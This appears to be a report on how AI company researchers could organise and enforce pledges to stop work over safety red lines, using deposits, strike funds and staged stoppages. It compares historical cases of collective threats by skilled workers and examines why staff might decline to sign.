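Members can escape the fines fairly easily by resigning. In *Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB* (1985), the Court upheld a ruling that a union may not stop its members from resigning during a strike, or fine them for working after they resign. A researcher who wanted to work through a stoppage could leave the union the night before. The risk of a fine would therefore deter few people from joining, and few from working during a stoppage. Signatories who have not formed a union cannot rely on these rulings.

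### Deposits and strike funds

A deposit can also give people a reason to keep a pledge without involving a court. Each signatory could leave money with the escrow that holds the names. She would get it back if she stopped work when the pledge required it, and lose it if she kept working.

A researcher who earns $600,000 a year would lose about $50,000 by going 30 days without pay. If she would forfeit a $20,000 deposit by breaking her pledge, she would still save $30,000 by breaking it. She would keep it only if her conscience, her reputation and her belief in the cause were together worth more than $30,000 to her. The deposit helps, but to be enough on its own to offset the lost pay, it would have to be as large as that pay.

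A researcher who keeps her pledge loses only the interest on her deposit, perhaps $1,000 a year. But someone who has just bought a house or joined the company last month may not have $20,000 to spare. Others will worry about losing the deposit if they refuse to strike over what they believe is a false alarm. The escrow agent also has to find out who stopped work. For a full stoppage, a payslip showing unpaid leave would be enough. If signatories promised only to refuse capability work while staying in their jobs, as in the report's first example, an outsider could hardly check whether they had done so.

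A strike fund rewards people for keeping the promise, because its trustees would pay only signatories who had stopped work. If 200 researchers each lost $50,000 and the fund replaced half of that, it would need $5 million. A fund would attract signatories, particularly those with less money saved, whereas a deposit would put them off.

The fund could not realistically cover dismissal, because much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in company shares. Saunders describes exit agreements at OpenAI under which departing staff could lose millions of dollars in shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public. If 200 people each stood to lose $1 million in shares, compensating them would cost $200 million. Few donors could afford that, and one that could might be a rival AI company that would profit from the stoppage. The trustees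 should publish the names of large donors and refuse money from AI developers, or management will tell staff that a competitor is paying them to strike.

The escrow could pay forfeited deposits into the strike fund, which would compensate workers who kept the pledge when their colleagues broke it. Neither the organisers nor the panel should receive any of this money, since they would then profit from declaring a breach.

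### Public names

Publishing the signers' names is a much easier way to enforce a pledge. Once the pledge takes effect, everyone can see who signed, and colleagues, friends and future employers can think less of those who did not follow through. The Dutch banks' register works partly like this, although only banks can read it and a committee must first find the person guilty.

Making names public would probably deter more people from signing than any of the measures above except a binding contract. Many people signed the two open letters of 2026 anonymously, although neither letter asked them to stop work.

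A list of signatories also doesn't show who stopped. Organisers could publish the names of people who broke the pledge, but some of them would have good reasons, such as a sick child or a visa that depends on continuous employment, and strangers might harass them. Publishing the names of people who confirm that they have stopped would be kinder and almost as effective. Colleagues could work out who was missing, and those who knew the reasons could take them into account.

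### Starting with something cheap

Signatories can also find out who will follow through before they commit to a long stoppage. They could begin with a joint letter, then stop work for a day, and start the long stoppage only if enough people took part in the short one. The pledge would then have a second quota, which counts people who have acted. The Free State Project, for example, might have looked very different if its 20,000 had counted only people who had already spent a month in New Hampshire.

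A clause for the company in the earlier examples might read:

> When the second panel confirms a breach, the signatories send management a joint letter, with their names, asking it to correct the breach within three days. If management does not, the signatories stop work for one day, and each tells the escrow that she has done so. If at least 150 people stopped, all signatories stop work for 30 days, starting the next morning. If fewer did, the pledge requires nothing more of anyone. The strike fund pays only people who stopped. The escrow returns a signatory's deposit at the end of the 30 days if she took part throughout, or after the first day if the stoppage goes no further.

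Suppose 200 people have signed and only 120 stop work on the first day. The stoppage ends there, and each of the 120 has lost a day's pay, about $2,300 on the salary above, instead of $50,000. Management has also seen that the group is smaller than it claimed, which will weaken its next threat. But it is better for the signers to discover this after one day than a week into a long stoppage. Employees who doubt that their colleagues will follow through should find this version easier to sign.

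The first steps may occasionally be enough. OpenAI adopted the commitment that Saunders and his colleagues wanted after they had only argued for it in an internal discussion. But the letter and the one-day stoppage also give management four days to finish a release, reassign work or put pressure on the signatories. If the red line concerns a model that the company could release overnight, the signatories may prefer to hold the one-day stoppage earlier, when the first panel reports.

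A signatory could still join an easy one-day stoppage and then work through the month-long one that matters. Her deposit and having told her colleagues that she was taking part give her some reason not to, but a pledge among 200 employees cannot do much more to stop her.

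## What happened when skilled workers threatened to stop work together?

Skilled workers have won large concessions by threatening to leave together, mainly when their employer could not replace them before a fixed date. They have done much worse when others were willing to do the work they refused. Several of the technology cases below mixed petitions, protests and resignations, and only one was a clear threat by most of a company's staff to leave together.

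### The missile-defence pledge

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to find ways of shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge against it. Signatories promised not to seek or accept the programme's money. They thought a reliable shield was not technically feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. They also worried that Congress would fund the programme more readily if famous universities took part.

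By the middle of 1986, several thousand professors and senior researchers had signed the pledge, along with many graduate students. The signers included more than half of the faculty at the country's 20 leading physics departments. Most of them could keep the pledge fairly easily because they had other research funding.

Programme officials replied that they already had far more applications than they could fund. They also spent most of their budget at national laboratories and defence contractors, where few people had signed the pledge. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, and the pledge may have contributed by showing what eminent physicists thought of the programme. But other critics were making the same technical arguments, so the pledge's effect is hard to judge.

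AI workers would start from a stronger position than the professors who boycotted the missile programme. The programme could manage without those professors, but an AI company already depends on the people who would stop work.

### Hospital staff who handed in their notice

Finnish nurses made a threat that was much harder to ignore. In the autumn of 2007, about 13,000 members of the union Tehy signed resignation notices effective 19 November. They wanted a pay rise of about 24%, considerably more than their municipal employers had offered. Hospitals could not replace thousands of trained nurses in a few weeks, least of all in intensive care. Politicians had also promised nurses better pay in that spring's election campaign, which made it awkward for the government to call the demand unreasonable.

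A few days before the deadline, the Finnish parliament passed an emergency law that let the authorities order nurses to work if patients would otherwise be in danger. The law covered even nurses who had resigned. The two sides settled as the notices were about to take effect. Tehy said its members would receive rises of 22% to 28% over four years, close to the percentage it had wanted but spread over a longer period.

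Czech hospital doctors tried the same method three years later, under the slogan "Thank you, we are leaving". About 3,800 of them, roughly a quarter of the country's hospital doctors, gave notice at the end of 2010 and were due to leave on 1 March 2011. They wanted basic pay of 1.5 to 3 times the national average wage. Hospitals in Germany and Austria were hiring at much higher salaries, and EU rules let Czech doctors practise there, so those who gave notice risked much less than workers with no other job to go to.

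The Czech government at first said it could not afford the rises, and drew up plans to move patients and use army doctors. In mid-February it agreed to increases of 5,000 to 8,000 crowns a month, roughly $300 to $450 at the time, and the doctors withdrew their notices. The increases were substantial but well short of what the doctors had demanded.

A signed resignation notice is much stronger evidence of commitment than a signature on a letter, because the person who signs it will be out of a job on a set date if the employer does nothing. Dated notices would test a pledge in the same way as the previous section's suggestion of a one-day stoppage before a long one. But they would be much more dangerous for the signatories, because an employer could accept notices from the people it most wanted to lose.

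Pay disputes are also easier to settle than disputes over red lines. The nurses and the government could each concede a few percentage points or a few months. Researchers who want outside testing before a release could perhaps accept a shorter test, but they could not accept half of the tests and still say the company had kept its promise.

### Project Maven

Technology workers won their best-known victory at Google, without ever formally threatening to stop work together. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Andrias describes how employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. About a dozen resigned.

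Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive government contracts, and that management postponed the feature. The nine were a tiny fraction of Google's staff, but they were the ones the company had asked to build it.

Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and then published a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It could afford to lose the contract, which executives had told staff was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that they hoped for much more later. Losing a few good engineers, with the resulting bad publicity, could easily cost more than $9 million.

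The success did not last. According to Lovely, the data company Palantir took over the Maven contract. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the military has since used Maven for targeting in the war with Iran. Google removed its promise about weapons from its website in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement went ahead even though more than 600 employees signed a letter against it.

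Google's staff therefore kept the company out of some military work for several years, but did not stop the work itself. That is a reasonable result for someone who mainly wants to avoid taking part, but a poor one for someone who thinks the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, as many supporters of a safety pledge do.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave for Microsoft

OpenAI's staff made the technology industry's clearest joint threat, and it worked within days. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire both men to run a new AI research group.

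By the end of 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They said they might resign and join the new group at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. Microsoft had assured them all of jobs, and one of its executives said publicly that it would match their pay. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

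Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI employees had little to lose by leaving. The researcher in the earlier calculation expected to lose $150,000 by taking part in a stoppage, but an OpenAI employee who moved to Microsoft might have lost no salary and would have kept many of the same colleagues. Signing was also fairly safe, because most of the senior staff had signed and nobody would expect Altman to punish people for demanding his return.

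Staff also had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if the company had fallen apart. Press reports later suggested that many signatories had little wish to work at Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff. But testing it would have been very risky for the board, which might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

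This case shows that nearly all the staff of a leading AI company can agree on a demand over a weekend, and that those in charge may then have to accept it. However, the 2023 signatories wanted the same thing as their chief executive and the company's largest investor. Researchers who stopped work over safety would probably be opposing both.

They would also have trouble finding an equivalent of Microsoft's offer. A competitor might gladly hire 200 researchers who had walked out of a rival, but if they did the same work there, they would only have moved the danger to another company. An offer that supported a safety pledge would have to come from an employer that did not want them to build more capable models, such as a university or a safety institute, and few of those could match the pay.

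### Google dismisses protesters in 2024

Google responded very differently to a staff protest in 2024. The protesters wanted it to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April, a few dozen people occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total, and it kept the contract.

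Google would have had little reason to expect a serious loss of labour from this protest. Its parent company, Alphabet, had about 180,000 employees at the time and dismissed fewer than one in 3,000 of them. The protesters disrupted offices for a day but had not organised a larger group to stop work if the company refused. The contract was also worth far more than the one Google gave up in 2018.

Some of the dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases, that Google had illegally punished them for protesting together over their working conditions. Some said they had not taken part in the sit-ins at all. Google maintained that everyone it dismissed had been involved in disrupting its offices. Even a successful complaint offers limited protection. Andrias writes that the penalties for illegally firing workers who organise are so weak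 that they are nearly nonexistent.

Sofia Liguori, then an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, said she learned about Nimbus because of the dismissals, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later joined the effort to form a union there.

### Have successes become rarer?

The contrast between 2018 and 2024 fits a wider claim by Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, that technology workers now succeed less often. In March 2025 he searched a database of US newspapers for articles about workers at Google and Microsoft, and got 11,859 results. He narrowed these to 1,201 by headline, then read those in full and found 154 relevant articles, which described 153 actions. An action was anything a person or group deliberately did for a political or social goal, so both one engineer's resignation and a petition with thousands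 of names counted.

Abdalla found 33 leaks to the press, 33 petitions and other quiet internal protests, and 25 lawsuits. Together these make up about 60% of the actions. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28%, while protests about war or Palestine made up 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have since fallen, though this may be because newspapers covered fewer of them. Abdalla's list overlapped by only about 40% with an existing database of collective action in the industry, so each probably misses many actions.

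He did not record whether each action succeeded, so his claim that successes have become rarer rests on well-known examples. These include Maven and Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google cancelled after staff objected. A yearly count of wins and losses would have been much better evidence.

Other evidence is mixed on how much technology workers' leverage has declined since Maven. Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies collective action by technology workers, says in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) that those who protested over social issues between roughly 2014 and 2019 had mostly faced retaliation or been ignored. If Mazo is right, Maven was unusual even then, and the decline since may be smaller than it looks. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had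 weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

Abdalla gives two reasons for the decline. Companies now retaliate more against workers who protest, as the 2024 dismissals suggest. They also sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of staff pressure. Giving way to staff then costs more, because the company would breach its contract as well as lose the income. An AI company could weaken a safety pledge in the same way, by promising a large customer a new model on a fixed date.

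In the same study, Abdalla asked activists who were current or recent employees of Google and Microsoft to compare 37 kinds of action. They rated strikes and disruptive protests at work as the most effective and the riskiest kinds of protest. They considered quitting one of the riskier actions, and less effective than most of the alternatives. Only five people completed the full comparison, and people who had been dismissed or ignored might have answered differently from those who had won. Still, the ratings support a pledge under which signatories stop work without quitting.

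### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are now trying to build a lasting organisation before they threaten anything. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, dates the start of their campaign to February 2025, when Google dropped its promise about weapons. They have four main demands:

- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
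- It should restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

DeepMind's UK workers who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted on whether to ask the company to recognise the union, and 98% were in favour. Headlines in May 2026 announced that DeepMind's UK workers had "voted to unionise", but Nolan pointed out that the wider staff had not voted. The union has not published how many members it has at DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether the 98% represents 50 people or 500.

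The Communication Workers Union and Unite gave management ten working days to recognise them. Google DeepMind declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to both staff who wanted a union and those who did not.

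On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. Bot Mutiny puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts it at 1,200. She wrote on 1 December that the vote would happen soon and that organisers hoped more than half of the staff would take part. In early December the date of the vote was still not public.

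Google has been more welcoming to another union elsewhere in its UK business. To comply with new employment law, it agreed to let Prospect hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 UK employees. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* notes that the agreement does not apply to DeepMind.

Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, that its managers worry a good deal about losing staff, and that its researchers are hard to replace. Her publisher, The Worker Agency, sympathises with workers' campaigns, and most of her information came from people who support the union. But the company's unwillingness to push back harder is some evidence for her view. She describes management as "timid", a description that would not have fit Google in April 2024.

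Steinhorn also reports that DeepMind now argues a recognised union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts staff work on. If that argument succeeds, the staff could win their ballot and still have no right to bargain over any of their four demands.

### Has anyone held a research strike?

The research strike, the quiet slowdown on core products described earlier, is the most interesting part of the campaign for anyone designing a safety pledge. The Communication Workers Union told Nolan that research strikes were part of the wider campaign, but Computer Weekly wrote that staff were only considering them. I found no report that a group at DeepMind has held one.

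The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, Liguori began what she called a personal "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. She resigned in October 2026 and said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

Her protest shows the weakness of a secret stoppage. A manager who sees one engineer on leave has no reason to connect it with a contract, and a manager who sees 50 people making slow progress on a model may put it down to technical problems.

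Liguori's resignation may have achieved more. She published the terms of DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers from ever criticising the company. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind is now looking to amend those terms, including for existing staff. Changing a contract clause costs an employer much less than giving up a military customer, so this does not show that resigning would have won any of the union's demands.

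### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

Greg Brockman, whose return OpenAI's staff had demanded in 2023, was in a dispute with them in 2026. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour AI. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Many OpenAI employees saw the money as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

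In May, staff pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's links with the group. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal messages, that the company's chief strategy officer showed staff a preview of a blog post on 1 June. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it.

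Ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the group had become and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports the message, citing the New York Times. The public did not learn of the message until the end of September.

It is unclear how many employees took part, and there is no sign that they threatened to stop work together. Their leverage seems to have come from being able to find jobs elsewhere. Emarat Al Youm (2026), a United Arab Emirates newspaper that summarised the Semafor article, reported that staff had warned management that skilled people might leave for competitors such as Anthropic. A company can take that warning seriously without a pledge, because each researcher can leave independently.

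Semafor's headline gives the employees full credit for Brockman's decision, but the dates leave some doubt. Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first three months of 2026, so it was already more than a month late when staff met Lehane in May. Brockman may have been having second thoughts for other reasons or responding to earlier complaints. Judging by his own message, his colleagues' anger was probably at least part of the reason.

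The effect outside the company was small. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In late October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In July, some OpenAI staff had said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group, less than a hundredth of the donation Brockman withheld.

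Staff may have had more influence on OpenAI's own policy. They had also objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that OpenAI dropped its support in the following weeks and endorsed a much stronger bill. OpenAI had other reasons to switch, since it was trying to persuade Washington to copy state laws it could accept. But staff are best placed to win demands like this one, which the company could meet immediately and without anyone else's agreement.

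### What the successful threats had in common

The Finnish nurses, the Czech doctors and the OpenAI staff all had employers that could not replace them in time. Each group set a deadline, or created such an emergency that it did not need one. Each also asked for something the people in charge could grant on their own, such as money or a change of management.

The less successful groups lacked at least one of these advantages. Other scientists accepted the missile-defence money, and Palantir took the Maven contract. There were too few Nimbus protesters for their loss to hurt Google, and they were asking it to break a very large contract.

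The 200 researchers in this report's first example would share some of the strengths of the successful groups. Their company could not easily replace them within 30 days, and it could meet their demand by arranging two months of outside testing, a much smaller concession than giving up a business. But a rival could launch its own model during those two months, so management might consider even that concession too large.

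AI researchers would also put pressure on their employer much more slowly than nurses do. A hospital without nurses is in trouble within hours. An AI company that has already trained a model can release it and earn money from it while its researchers are away, so it may decide to wait out a 30-day stoppage. Liguori argues that products like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, so the engineers who keep them running could have a faster effect. But if those engineers stopped work, they would also hurt customers outside the dispute, and a government might respond as Finland's did.

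| Case | Demand | Numbers | What made the threat credible | Employer's or government's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | No university research for the programme | Several thousand researchers, plus students | Eminent signatories, but others wanted the money | Funded other applicants | The programme continued, with less money than requested |
| Finnish nurses, 2007 | About 24% more pay | About 13,000 | Signed notices with a fixed date | Emergency law, then a settlement | Rises of 22–28% over four years |
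| Czech doctors, 2010–11 | Basic pay of 1.5 to 3 times the average wage | About 3,800 | Signed notices and better-paid jobs abroad | Crisis plans, then a settlement | Rises of 5,000–8,000 crowns a month |
| Project Maven, 2018 | That Google leave the project | About 4,000 signatures; about a dozen resignations | Loss of engineers over a small contract | Did not renew; promised not to build weapons | Palantir took over; Google dropped its promise in 2025 |
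| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | More than 700 of about 770 | Job offers from Microsoft | Gave way within days | Altman returned |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | An end to Project Nimbus | A few dozen | Very little | About 50 dismissals | Google kept the contract |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | An end to military use; a right to refuse work | 1,000 to 1,200 staff covered; membership unpublished | Researchers who are hard to replace | Declined recognition; joined talks | Awaiting a decision on a ballot |
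| Brockman dispute, 2026 | Distance from Leading the Future | Unknown | Staff could move to rivals | Public statement; no second donation | The group kept spending |

We cannot tell from these eight cases how often such threats succeed. They are well known because something dramatic happened. Newspapers would probably never report a threat that management quietly gave in to, or one that collapsed after a week of private messages. Workers also choose when to make a threat. The OpenAI staff acted when Microsoft had just offered them jobs, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have done a month earlier.

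The cases show that a large majority of an AI company's staff can force its leaders to reverse a major decision in less than a week. They also show that a government can order people back to work even after they have resigned, and that an employer can dismiss a small group of protesters without conceding anything. None of the eight groups was trying to enforce a limit on what an AI model could do.

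These cases also don't show whether signatories would follow through. The hospital staff and the OpenAI employees won before they had to leave, so nobody knows how many of the 13,000 nurses would have stayed at home or how many of the 700 would have gone to Microsoft.

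## Why might AI workers decline to join?

A researcher can believe that her employer is about to do something dangerous and still have sensible reasons not to sign a pledge. She may prefer to free ride on colleagues who sign, though a well-chosen quota can reduce this. She may also fear for her shares, visa or job, disagree with her colleagues about the danger, or doubt that stopping work would achieve anything.

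### Shares, visas and careers

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), staff must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with no Anthropic shares, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

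Other staff had much more to lose, and few people would choose to anger their employer while it was preparing to list on the stock market. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value approaching $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing to list too, reportedly at more than $1 trillion, though its timetable had slipped towards 2027.

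A stoppage puts less at risk than a resignation, because a worker who stops for 30 days keeps her job and can continue earning shares afterwards. The main financial danger is dismissal. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will dismiss her for taking part. Her expected loss from dismissal is $150,000, three times the $50,000 in pay she would lose during the stoppage. A strike fund that replaced half her pay would cover only an eighth of her total expected loss of $200,000.

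However, a company is easier to embarrass just before a stock market listing. Nolan notes that both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors in a prospectus. Neither would want to tell them that 200 of its researchers had pledged to stop work if it broke a safety promise. But signatories who frightened investors would also reduce the value of their own shares and those of colleagues who had not signed.

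Some researchers also have to consider their visas. A worker in the US on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Taking part in a strike does not by itself end her status, so the main risk is again dismissal. A good AI researcher could probably find a sponsor in 60 days, but it would most likely be another AI company, where she might do the same work.

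Organisers could let visa holders sign the joint letter without promising to stop work. They should then not count those signatures towards the quota, or a pledge with 150 signatures might lead only 100 people to stop work.

There is less evidence of lasting career damage. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he would soon join the evaluator METR. But he is a safety researcher who moved to a safety organisation. Rival companies might be wary of hiring an engineer who trains large models and has joined a stoppage.

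### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

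The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the hack, to disappear. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

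The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them, collected in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, differ considerably:

- **Korbak** said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** said the company thought he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied leaking anything.
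- **Wang** said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking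 out". They did not say what the breach was. The company also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not its only reason for firing them.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Astral Codex Ten claims the leak accusations now seem to be false, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private. But as Understanding AI points out, a company that had punished people for raising safety concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it. Colleagues therefore learn little from OpenAI's denial.

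Balesni wrote, and Korbak later told the Journal, that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's remaining staff had not commented on the dismissals at all. They may have been afraid, or they may not have wanted to discuss the dismissals in public.

The phone searches are a risk for pledge organisers because a company looking for a leak could easily find messages about a pledge. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Organisers can protect themselves best by never exchanging company information. This should be easier for them than it was for Korbak, who had to discuss a sensitive investigation with outsiders as part of his job.

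None of the three had threatened to stop work, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a joint threat. Dismissing 200 researchers would harm the company far more than dismissing three. Wang concluded that staff had to act together. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), she warned that the three would not be the last to be fired unless employees took a stand.

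A pledge could call for a one-day stoppage if a company dismisses a signatory. But a company would rarely say it had dismissed someone for signing, so the panel would have to work out the real motive. Outsiders still cannot do this for the three dismissals at OpenAI. Dismissed workers may also have legal remedies, but these depend on what the protest was about.

### Colleagues who disagree about the danger

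Many AI workers have not publicly supported even a mild call for caution. Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies. If she was right, about nine in ten had not signed a petition that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Some may never have seen it, and others may have agreed but avoided petitions on principle. Still, organizers of a pledge to stop work would be asking for a much bigger commitment.

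Surveys also suggest that researchers disagree widely about the risk. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. When the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

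Neither survey focused on staff at the leading companies, and both are now old. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If his impression is accurate, that would help a pledge, because senior staff are the hardest to replace.

Colleagues also disagree about whether their own employer is the problem. Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they consider their company better run than its competitors. Even Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. An Anthropic researcher could reasonably conclude that a pledge is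 needed at OpenAI but not at her own company.

Workers who disagree about the danger of AI can still sign the same pledge if they accept its red line. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the end of September over what he saw as a poor safety culture. According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. He and a colleague who puts the risk of extinction above 10% could both support a rule against releasing dangerous models before outside testing.

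AI workers would find it harder to agree on a long list of red lines. Suppose that 200 of a company's 300 researchers would accept a rule about biological weapons and 180 would accept one about automated research. If only 120 would accept both, a pledge combining the two rules would miss a quota of 150 signatures, although a separate pledge for either rule could meet it. Organisers should poll staff on the exact wording before collecting names, and offer separate pledges if necessary.

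### Would a stoppage change anything?

A researcher who fears AI may also fear that stopping work will let a less careful company take the lead. Axios reported in July that companies and policymakers in the US have the same worry about China, whose developers offer models that anyone can download and have been catching up.

A pledge could make this problem worse, because the people most willing to sign may be concentrated at the company that takes safety most seriously. Almost half of the early signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" came from Anthropic. A pledge would probably reach its quota there first, leaving Anthropic's rivals free to carry on.

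A short stoppage might not reduce the company's lead by much. Suppose the company is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and the signatories do a third of its work on making models more capable. If they stop for 30 days and the lost work is proportional, the company would lose about 10 days and still be 50 days ahead. The loss would be larger if the signatories included the only people who could keep a large training run going. But a company that really is the most careful should rarely cross the red line.

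Workers at rival companies could also make their pledges conditional on each other. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of OpenAI's leaders ordering staff to build a model with less readable reasoning because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. An organised group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike over the same design. If both groups said yes, neither company would have to fear that the other would build the model first. Astral Codex Ten notes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it, and that such a deal might be borderline legal. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies about much the same problem when OpenAI dismissed him.

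Companies would also struggle to replace their best researchers. Astral Codex Ten says that good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars each, while Lovely mentions pay packages worth as much as a billion. These figures describe a small elite, and 200 signatories might include only a few such people. If the signatories who stopped work were all safety researchers, the company could keep training models with fewer people checking them. Organisers therefore need to recruit the people who train models and run the computing clusters, even though safety staff will probably be easier to persuade.

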